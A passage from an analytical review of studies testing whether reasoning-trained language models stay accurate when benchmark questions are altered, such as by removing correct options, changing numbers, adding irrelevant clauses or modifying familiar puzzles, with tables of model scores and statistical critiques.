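| *Average of 14 models* | 47.5% → 41.9% | 61.5% → 56.3% |

As Elhady and colleagues emphasise, CoT didn't prevent the drop, which averaged 5.6 points with direct prompting and 5.2 with CoT. But CoT kept its advantage over direct prompting, which was 14.0 points before the change and 14.4 after. The distilled models led the standard ones by about 20 points on both versions with CoT but trailed by 12 to 18 points with direct prompting, so reasoning training helped them only when they could write out their reasoning.

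The prompting comparison isn't perfectly matched, since only the direct prompts included solved examples. The design also dilutes the effect of removing the correct option. If a fifth of the questions stay unchanged and a quarter of the rest lose their correct option, only 20% of all questions have a missing answer. A 2-point overall drop could therefore come from a 10-point drop on those questions. These results don't contradict the much larger changes in Bedi and colleagues' test, where every question had a missing answer.

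### How models use the options

A list of options contains information, and reasoning-trained models are especially good at using it. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on questions with and without options. Nearly all the larger models (above roughly 50 billion weights) did 30 to 40 points better when they saw the options before reasoning, and the difference was larger still for reasoning-trained models. The researchers measure "exploitation" as the part of this gain that guessing can't explain:

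Exploitation = (accuracy with options − 1/k) − accuracy without options × (k − 1)/k

k is the number of options. If a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them, its exploitation is (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

Raman and colleagues found that when a reasoning-trained model was right with options and wrong without them, it had solved the problem roughly and then picked the nearest option in only about 23% of cases. Options can also help in other ways, for example by letting a model try each one in an equation.

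The researchers also hid the questions and showed only the options. Reasoning-trained models beat standard models by 12.6 points on this test. When they replaced a random option with "none", the lead shrank to 5.3 points. The reasoning-trained models chose "none" 56% of the time, compared with 30% for standard models, although that was the right answer only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, the reasoning-trained models often treated the item as a trick question.

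A tendency to treat questions as tricks and choose "none" would raise a model's score on any test where "none" is always correct. This tendency might explain some of the reasoning-trained models' lead in the medical and MMLU studies, but probably not all of it, because these models were more selective about choosing "none" when they could see the question. DeepSeek-R1-70B chose "none" on 58% of the questions where it was correct, and rarely chose it when another option was correct.

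"Exploitation" may also be too harsh a word. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on the answer options alone, with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 of 36 when the models also saw the question. Some of the written reasoning relied on shallow cues. On a question about exothermic reactions, one model picked "car engine" because the other options were kitchen items, and it no longer answered correctly when the researchers changed the correct answer to a kitchen item too.

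More often, the models recalled facts or tried to infer the question. In a sample of school science items where they had inferred a question, it matched the real one in 83% of the successful cases and 9% of the failures. Students with partial knowledge do much the same. A model that loses accuracy when the correct option is removed may therefore be losing useful evidence, and it could have been reasoning well with that evidence.

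### Does a drop show pattern matching?

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. They take the drops as evidence of pattern matching. But the substitution changes the task. A model can answer the original question by judging the correct option more likely than the others, but to answer the modified one, it has to be confident that all the other options are wrong. If it correctly rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

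A model could avoid this by producing the answer itself and then checking whether it is listed, but that is harder than recognising the answer in a list. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested six recent models on MedQA questions with and without the options. Without the options, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 76.5%, and the other five models lost between 23 and 29 percentage points. These drops are about as large as many of those in Bedi and colleagues' study, even though there were no options to mislead the models. Free-text answers are harder to grade, so the drops aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the loss of a recognisable answer could explain much of the drop in Bedi and colleagues' study.

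Some models also seem to avoid the "none" option. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the modified MMLU questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been avoiding the correct option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that this option is usually wrong. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) found that most models failed to choose "None of the above" even when the prompt included solved examples where it was correct. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the exceptions. The paper hypothesizes that models pick whichever option seems least wrong, which would work on ordinary questions and fail when every listed answer is wrong.

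In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) ran a control on a dozen small, older models. When "None of these" replaced a wrong option, most scores rose slightly, and when it replaced the correct one, they fell. The phrase's presence alone evidently doesn't confuse models. We would expect the slight rise if models tend to dismiss the phrase, since they then have one fewer plausible wrong answer.

This aversion is itself a learned pattern, so Bedi and colleagues are partly right. But the pattern is in how people write exams, so a model could have learned it and still understand the medicine.

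The substitution can also remove superficial cues. If the correct option is longer than the others, for example, replacing it with "none of the other answers" removes length as a cue. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, lengthened the correct options in MMLU without adding helpful information, and the score of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 60.3% to 89.0%. GPT-4o gained only 4.5 points. Losing accuracy because a length cue is gone would be a clearer sign of shallow pattern matching, though the effect is probably small in strong models.

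These questions can be difficult for people too. Elhady and colleagues cite research, including studies by Odegard and Koen (2007) and Little (2023), which found that a "none of the above" option can lower students' confidence and lead them to avoid it even when it is correct. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) also describes parallels between people and language models on such questions. Neither Bedi and colleagues nor Sánchez Salido and colleagues gave their modified questions to people, so we don't know how much a competent doctor's or student's score would drop.

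The differences between models are more informative than the drops in accuracy. All the models in a study were tested on the same questions with the correct answer removed, yet the reasoning-trained ones usually lost less accuracy. They may be better at rejecting wrong options, better at producing the answer unaided, or more willing to choose "none". Random replacement controls for much of that willingness, and under it the reasoning-trained models kept their lead but didn't extend it much.

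### Models from 2026

Newer models still seem to do worse when the correct answer is missing. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical exam questions. The correct answer is "None of the above" for 115 of them and "I don't know or cannot answer" for another 162. With medium reasoning, the model chose "None of the above" on 73.9% of the questions where it was correct. Its overall results imply that it got about 95% of the ordinary questions right. Because these are different questions, the 21-point gap isn't directly comparable to the drops in the earlier studies.

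The same study also ran GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off, and its overall accuracy fell from 82.7% to 80.7%, a difference of 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). Reasoning therefore helped a little on a benchmark where "none of the other answers" is correct for a fifth of the questions. We can't tell from overall accuracy whether it helped more on those questions than on the rest.

In another recent test, Du and colleagues replaced the correct option in 2,382 clinical questions with "none of the other answers" and made 23 models choose without writing any reasoning. Most of the models were poor at recognising that the correct answer was missing. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's low error rate in Eltahir and colleagues' study suggests that a strong model can often do this with little or no written reasoning, at least when the answer depends on a passage it has been given.

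Reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to reject the choices it is given. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) compared Qwen models with thinking on and off on medical questions that included an option to abstain. Thinking raised accuracy slightly and made the models slightly less likely to abstain. Abstaining is different from judging every listed answer wrong, but the result suggests that the suspicion Raman and colleagues saw in reasoning-trained models may not apply everywhere.

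## Changed numbers and irrelevant details in maths problems

Researchers can change the numbers in a maths problem, or add an irrelevant detail, without changing the method that solves it. (The MATH-Perturb benchmark also includes harder changes that make the original method fail.) The model has to produce a number in both versions, so these changes avoid the main difficulty with "none of the other answers" questions, which require a different skill from the originals.

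### How GSM-Symbolic works

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. One question describes 62 toys, including 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and asks how many of the rest are bouncy balls (all 14). Its template replaces the names and numbers with variables, sets a range for each number, and requires the four kinds of toy to add up to the total. A program picks values that meet these conditions and calculates the new answer. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, or 5,000 in all.

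A second test, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini, an early reasoning-trained model from OpenAI, and the standard model Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

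### The 2024 results

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models using CoT prompts with eight solved examples. Changing the names and numbers in the questions usually lowered scores by a few points, with Phi-3.5-mini falling from 88.0% to 82.1%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores far more. Phi-3-mini scored 85% on the original questions but 18% on GSM-NoOp, which contains these clauses. The researchers hypothesised that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and were trying to replicate steps from their training data.

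Two of the four OpenAI models were reasoning-trained. The table also includes a version of the test with two extra clauses that do affect the answer, such as a further price band and a discount. The advantages are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two extra relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (reasoning-trained) | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
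| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| *o1-mini's advantage* | −2.0 | +2.8 | +16.7 | +11.9 |
| o1-preview (reasoning-trained) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| *o1-preview's advantage* | +1.0 | −2.2 | +6.0 | +14.3 |

Changing the names and numbers made little difference to either comparison. When the problems included an irrelevant clause, the reasoning-trained models gained leads of 12 and 14 points, even though their own scores fell by 27.0 points for o1-mini and 18.6 for o1-preview.

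Those leads may have more to do with difficulty than with distraction. All four models scored at least 93% on the original questions, which left almost no room for a lead. The two extra relevant clauses contain nothing misleading, yet they gave o1-mini a bigger lead than the irrelevant clause did. The models also aren't matched pairs, and all were given a CoT prompt, so the results can't show whether CoT prompting helped.

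### How much of the drop is chance?

A score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model gets 88 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 80% to 93%. Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1% on the new versions falls inside that range, so its drop could be due to chance.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, ran this kind of check on all 25 models. For 21 of them, scores on the original and new questions did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Three models did significantly worse on the new questions (Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral-7B), and Llama3-8B did significantly better. When the researchers pooled seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest). By contrast, every model's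 drop on GSM-NoOp was significant.

Two of the four significant results may come from errors in the original table. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B are both listed at 25.6% on the new questions, although their scores on the original questions differ by 17 points. The two versions of Llama3-8B also have identical scores on the new questions, although they differ by 13 points on the original ones.

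A non-significant result doesn't mean there was no drop, especially with so few original questions. Ivanova and colleagues also had only the overall scores, so they couldn't compare each question with its own variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models to get the individual answers. Using a statistical model that accounts for differences in template difficulty, they found significant changes in 8 of the 20. They hadn't corrected for running 20 tests, but only about one significant result would be expected by chance. Some of the drops therefore seem to be real, but the effect is much less general than Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested.

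In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. Their own test had treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact. They argue that a true reasoner that can solve a problem should solve it every time when only the names change, so the variation is evidence against reasoning. They concede that people also make slips, but expect these to be very rare on grade-school problems.

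This standard separates reasoning from pattern matching poorly. A model that reasons correctly but occasionally miscopies a number would fail it, and a model that had memorised the answer could pass, because changing only the names leaves the answer the same.

### Larger numbers

The new numbers also tend to be larger. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500, but the original total was 62. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in simple addition. From this, they estimated that it would get all three sums in that template right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters as large as the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark, although it comes from only one template.

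Długosz and colleagues found the same shift towards larger numbers across the full dataset. They measured the "number load" of each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers:

Number load = log₁₀(n₁) + log₁₀(n₂) + …

The cafeteria problem has a number load of 3.4 with 23, 20 and 6 apples, and 3.7 with 41, 17 and 8. When the researchers accounted for number load, the new versions no longer had a significant effect in four of the eight models.

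The researchers also reworded the solved examples in the prompt. In five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of the four alternative formats, two of which asked for Python code instead of written arithmetic. Phi-2's drop persisted with reworded examples but disappeared with code, which suggests that its weakness was arithmetic. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation other than learned patterns. Even these two models' drops could come from sensitivity to the prompt's format.

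All of these models are small and old. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems paired with their originals. With CoT prompting, its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. Two methods that had it write and run code were no more robust, although the differences between methods weren't significant (p = 0.096). Changing only the numbers in grade-school problems no longer seems to lower a good model's accuracy much, so it is a weak test of whether reasoning helps.

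### Irrelevant details that might matter

Chance can't explain the drops on GSM-NoOp, but ambiguity might. School maths problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed, so someone who reads that five kiwis were smaller than average may conclude that those five shouldn't count.

Some of the published errors are easier to excuse than others. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models compared only the items left after the donation, which is a defensible reading, and answered $39 instead of $60. Another question asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

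In March 2026, researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, using the same eight-example CoT format. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers made their own. They took ten versions of each of the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates and had Claude Opus 4.6 add a clause meant to be irrelevant to each version, which produced 945 usable questions. GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It classified only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as irrelevant.

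| Added clause | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shop offers 15% off orders of 50 or more anchors. | Accepted | The order in the question is too small to qualify. |
| A review found that three of Qasim's three-point baskets were really two-pointers. | Rejected | This could change his points total. |

The models' scores fell about as much as in the original study on the unaudited questions, but only 0 to 2 points on the audited ones, and none of these smaller drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that the models had mostly been making reasonable use of details that might have mattered. The basketball clause supports this conclusion, since a model that adjusted the total would be marked wrong for an arguably correct answer.

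The drop also vanished for GPT-4o, a standard model, so the audited test gives no sign that reasoning training makes models more robust to irrelevant details. There was almost no loss for it to prevent. The test also casts doubt on the leads that o1-mini and o1-preview had on GSM-NoOp in 2024. If many of those questions were ambiguous, the o1 models may have led because they were better at guessing what the question's author intended, rather than because they reasoned more reliably.

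The replication used 117 questions and accuracy was around 95%, so the margin of error is about 4 points. The test could therefore miss a small drop, though not one of 30 points. The new clauses may also differ from Apple's, although the similar drop on the unaudited set suggests that they were comparable.

The third, more serious weakness is that an audit by a language model could remove the most effective distractors along with the ambiguous clauses, because a clause likely to mislead one model may also be labelled possibly relevant by another. One rejected clause is hard to distinguish from an accepted one. The rejected clause said that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, which most shoppers would ignore when working out today's bill. The accepted clause said that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, when the question was about a later period.

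Claude Opus also audited the clauses and accepted about 36% of them. The two auditors' agreement was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the drop was indistinguishable from zero whichever auditor's selection was used. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one unusually strict filter. A better test would have people answer the questions, and would count a clause as irrelevant only if nearly all of them ignored it.

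In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, before asking the version that included it. For some models, this barely helped. That result is also hard to explain as pattern matching because, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, these models seem to have struggled to match a pattern that was in the prompt. But if a model treated the extra clause as a deliberate change to the problem, it would have had a reason not to copy the earlier solutions.

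Distractors seem to hurt weaker models more than new numbers do. *GSM-Plus* (2024), an earlier set of altered GSM8K questions, found that models mostly kept their accuracy when only the numbers changed but lost accuracy when the questions included distracting sentences. *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026) is a Bangla study of seven models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Distractors lowered standard models' scores by up to 41 points and those of reasoning-specialised models by 14 to 20, although the latter used about five times as many tokens. The reasoning-specialised models lost less than the worst-affected standard model, but we can't tell how general that difference was without the other standard models' drops.

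Paul and colleagues built a benchmark with 8,000 altered Bangla questions, including some with new numbers and some with irrelevant details. CoT prompting improved accuracy for most of the six models they tested. But the comparison prompt only presented the problem, so the models could still have written out steps without being asked.

### Competition problems with new numbers

Harder problems leave more room for reasoning-trained models to show an advantage. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) makes templates from problems in two American school mathematics competitions, the 2023 AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. In one problem, two cyclists ride towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, and the template changes their speeds. Most problems have five versions.

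The paper reports a loose score, which is the average accuracy over all the versions, and a strict score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right. The strict score can't be compared fairly with accuracy on the original problems, because it requires several correct answers instead of one. A model that solves each version 80% of the time, independently, would get all five versions right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), even if the new numbers made no difference.

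The study's headline result depends on the strict score. Yao and colleagues report that models trained by reinforcement learning lost an average of 47.9% of their AMC score, 58.8% on the 2024 AIME and 72.9% on the 2025 AIME. Those averages also include Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model without this training. Under the loose score, and without the base model, the picture is quite different:

| Average relative drop, loose score | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
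|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base model) | 38.5% | 27.1% | 34.2% |
| Five trained 7B models | 10.5% | 14.1% | 10.3% |

The trained models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the base model did. The next table shows four trained models' leads over their base models, in points, on the original problems and on the new versions (loose score).

| Trained model | Base model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
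|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 58.9 → 58.3 | 42.9 → 43.0 | 33.8 → 29.4 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 53.3 → 46.5 | 46.8 → 39.0 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.5 → 29.5 | 13.0 → 12.5 | 7.7 → 8.3 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.7 → 31.7 | 23.2 → 14.4 | 4.4 → 5.2 |

Every trained model kept at least 60% of its lead when the numbers in the problems were changed, and in five of the twelve comparisons the lead grew slightly. Oat-Zero-7B's lead shrank the most, on the 2024 AIME, so part of its apparent gain there may have been specific to the published problems.

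These pairs are among the closest available for measuring the effect of reinforcement learning, because each trained model builds on the base model beside it. But base models follow instructions poorly, so part of the trained models' lead may come from learning to state answers in the expected format, and changing the numbers would not remove that part.

The strongest models in the study lost little on the AMC, the easier competition. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini both scored 100% on the original problems and at least 98% on the new versions. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81.5% to 75.2% and o4-mini from 93.4% to 87.0%. Yao and colleagues didn't test a standard model of similar strength, so we can't tell from these results whether reasoning training made the drops smaller.

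### Putnam problems

The William Lowell Putnam Competition is an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Even strong models of 2024 failed most of its problems. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) created variations of 100 Putnam problems for *Putnam-AXIOM*. They reworded the problems, changed the variable names in all 100, and changed constants in 37. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 points lower on the variations, losing almost half its score.

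Comparing the drops in points shows little about which model was more robust, because o1-preview started from a much higher score than its rivals. Its 19.6-point drop looks severe for a reasoning-trained model, but GPT-4o scored only 19.4% on the original problems and could not have lost that much even by getting everything wrong. For the same reason, o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o must have shrunk if the two models' scores cover the same questions.

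Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) used a larger set of 1,051 Putnam problems in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* and separated two kinds of change. The first only renames the variables, in one version replacing them with random strings of letters. The second keeps the plan of the proof but changes the setting and the answer. For example, one original problem is to find the best proportions of a buoy made with two cones. The rewritten version has one cone, and the same five steps lead to a different equation.

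The researchers tested 18 models with zero-shot prompts. The OpenAI models provide the clearest comparison between reasoning-trained and standard models:

| Model | Original | Random names | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning-trained) | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.9% | 22.6% | 14.8% |
| *o3's advantage* | 26.6 | 24.2 | 23.8 |
| o4-mini (reasoning-trained) | 41.5% | 40.4% | 29.1% |
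| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.6% | 25.1% | 19.2% |
| *o4-mini's advantage* | 12.9 | 15.3 | 9.9 |

When the setting changed, the reasoning-trained models o3 and o4-mini stayed well ahead of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini respectively, but their leads shrank by about 3 points. They also lost a smaller share of their original scores. o3 lost 25% and GPT-4.1 lost 41%, while o4-mini lost 30% and GPT-4.1 mini lost 33%. None of these scores was near 100%, so a ceiling effect can't have hidden an advantage on the original problems, as it probably did on GSM8K. However, the models in each pair differ in more than reasoning training.

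Some of the new settings also made the problems harder. In the buoy problem, the answer changes from a simple ratio to the root of a cubic equation. Hao and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compare the difficulty of each pair without access to any test results. It rated 487 of the rewritten problems harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537, average accuracy fell 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, compared with about 10 points over the full set. Added difficulty seems to account for much of the overall drop. A small drop remained in 17 of the 18 models, although a language model's ratings are only a rough measure of difficulty.

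The problem persists in newer models. Hao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of 100 problems. Among the 76 with valid results for both versions, its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 32.9% when the setting changed. It solved only the original version of 24 problems and only the rewritten version of 6.

The researchers then gave four models the opening of an expert's solution to problems that they had solved in the original form but failed after a change. This significantly improved their results when only the variable names had changed, but not when the setting had. Knowing how to begin was evidently not enough for the models to apply a familiar method in a new setting.

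## Familiar problems altered so that the usual solution fails

Changing one word in a familiar problem can change its solution. Suppose a boat that does 15 km/h in still water travels downstream for 8 hours on a river flowing at 3 km/h. It covers 8 × (15 + 3) = 144 km, and the return trip at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h takes 12 hours. If the boat drifts downstream instead, it covers only 8 × 3 = 24 km, and returning at 12 km/h takes 2 hours. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, gave the drifting version to OpenAI's reasoning-trained model o1, which still answered 12 hours.

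Unlike changing only the numbers, altering a problem this way makes the remembered method wrong, so a model has to detect the change and find another solution. Whether reasoning helps seems to depend heavily on whether the new solution is harder or much easier than the old one.

### Harder versions of competition problems

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students rewrite 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American competition mathematics, in two ways each. The original method still works after a "simple" change but fails after a "hard" one, although both kinds of change edit the text about equally lightly.

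In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to pick three people, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. Seating twelve people would be a simple change, since the same method works and gives 12/220. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The person in the middle seat must therefore present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In about 30% of its failures, it treated the problem as the original and answered 1/12.

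All 18 models in the study received a zero-shot CoT prompt. The advantages below are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change | Drop, original to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning-trained) | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 21.1 points |
| *Advantage* | +4.3 | +8.2 | +11.1 | |
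| o1-mini (reasoning-trained) | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 points |
| *Advantage* | +27.2 | +33.0 | +39.1 | |

The paper's abstract reports drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, measured from the simple versions to the hard ones rather than from the originals. The reasoning-trained models lost many points by either measure, but their advantage grew because the standard models lost more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fell 25.8 points from the originals.

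Much of the drop probably occurs because the hard versions are more difficult. Huang and colleagues wanted them to need deeper mathematics, and their annotators often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for brute force. Difficulty could also explain why the reasoning models' advantage grew. In the Gemini pair, the more closely matched of the two pairs, the thinking model made 36% fewer errors than the standard one on the original problems and 34% fewer on the hard versions. The advantage grew because both models made many more errors on the hard versions, while the percentage reduction stayed about the same. This doesn't show that reasoning specifically protects a model against misapplying remembered methods.

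Some errors did come from remembered methods. Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's failures on hard versions of problems whose easier counterparts the model had solved. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. With only 20 cases each, that difference could easily be chance. The larger share also doesn't mean that o1-mini made more such errors, because it failed far fewer problems. Combined with the paper's scores, these shares give an estimate of about 8 memorisation errors per 100 hard problems for o1-mini and between 6 and 12 for Claude.

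Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt hardly helped. For the large commercial models, it fixed 24% to 40% of the errors on hard versions but caused nearly as many new ones, because the models followed a solution that no longer applied.

*Beyond Memorization* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence that difficulty matters more than unfamiliar wording. It tests models on puzzles about what each character knows. Most models coped with the classic, symmetric puzzles even when the story changed substantially, but they struggled with asymmetric versions that required several steps of inference.

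### Puzzles with one changed condition

Difficulty is a weaker explanation when the altered problem is as easy as the original. For their benchmark RoR-Bench, Yan and colleagues had 17 annotators collect simple Chinese puzzles and school problems and change a key condition in each. They excluded changes to numbers alone because models already handle those. In the original version of one of the 158 text pairs, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

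| Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking | 81.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.7% | 21.4% |
| *Advantage* | +8.2 | +2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 80.0% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 26.8% |
| *Advantage* | +2.7 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning-trained) | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9% | 18.7% |
| *Advantage* | +14.6 | +3.9 |
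| o1 (reasoning-trained) | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 21.3% |
| *Advantage* | +13.2 | +8.6 |

The advantage shrank in all four pairs, and for Claude it disappeared. Reasoning evidently helped these models carry out a familiar solution much more than it helped them detect that the solution no longer worked.

The scores may exaggerate how badly the models did, though. One puzzle asks how four people with a single swimming ring can cross a river within 17 minutes. The altered version says that three of them can swim, and the answer key gives a plan that takes 10 minutes. Yan and colleagues count it as a mistake when o1 uses the classic plan, in which someone keeps carrying the ring back. But that plan takes exactly 17 minutes, so it still answers the question. GPT-4o, which graded the answers, also disputed the problems unless it was firmly told not to question the answer key. The familiar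 versions may have misled GPT-4o too, or some of the keys may be debatable. The study has no human scores that would help settle this.

Reasoning-trained models clearly led on a second set of altered puzzles. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles, changing numbers in some and conditions in others so that the well-known answer was always wrong. They tested eleven models, and people graded the answers from the six commercial ones. Of these six, o3 solved 59.7% of the variants and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.4% to 48.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54.4% to 46.3%.

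The paper labels the models in each pair "thinking" and "non-thinking", but they also differ in size or generation, so reasoning may explain only part of the improvement. The improvement also varied between pairs. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that its non-thinking counterpart missed but missed 25 that the counterpart solved. The leading models solved nearly all the original puzzles, so those puzzles may have been too easy to reveal any lead the thinking models already had.

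### The Alice problems

In a well-known test of this kind, *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) asks models the same question and changes only the numbers: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is always M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. A model that just repeats the number of sisters in the question will always be wrong.

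The researchers used four versions with small numbers and ran each many times. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost always wrong when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. Asking it to think carefully, or to give only a number, didn't remove the difference. Models handled control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total, so the arithmetic and the family relations weren't the problem.

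*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning-trained models did clearly better than standard ones, but the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini still varied strongly between equivalent versions of the same problem. A benchmark with one version of each question could therefore rank two models differently depending on which numbers it uses.

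### When models override a stated condition

Models sometimes restate an unusual condition correctly and then solve the familiar problem anyway. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a puzzle about a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits. The population never grows, but a reasoning model reinterpreted the infertility as temporary and produced the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the classic puzzle.

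To measure this, they built a set of 84 competition problems with an added or altered condition and 80 puzzles whose altered versions have trivial solutions. They ran several models with thinking off and on, which makes these some of the best-matched comparisons available:

| Model (thinking off → on) | Altered AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% | 67.7% → 37.2% |
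| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% | 64.5% → 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% | 73.3% → 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% | 65.9% → 65.6% |

Thinking lowered accuracy in all twelve comparisons. The losses were large for both Qwen3 models, while those for Gemini, and for Claude on the mathematics problems, were small compared with the margins of error. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, so the results don't show that answering directly would work better.

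The models usually identified the condition. A language model checked the opening paragraphs of each response and rated Qwen3-32B as having interpreted the altered puzzles correctly 96% of the time with thinking on and 84% with it off. But of the responses that passed this check, only 38% reached the right answer with thinking on, compared with 74% with it off.

Jang and colleagues also capped Qwen3-32B's reasoning and forced it to answer when it reached the cap:

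| Cap on reasoning | Original AIME | Altered AIME |
|---|---|---|
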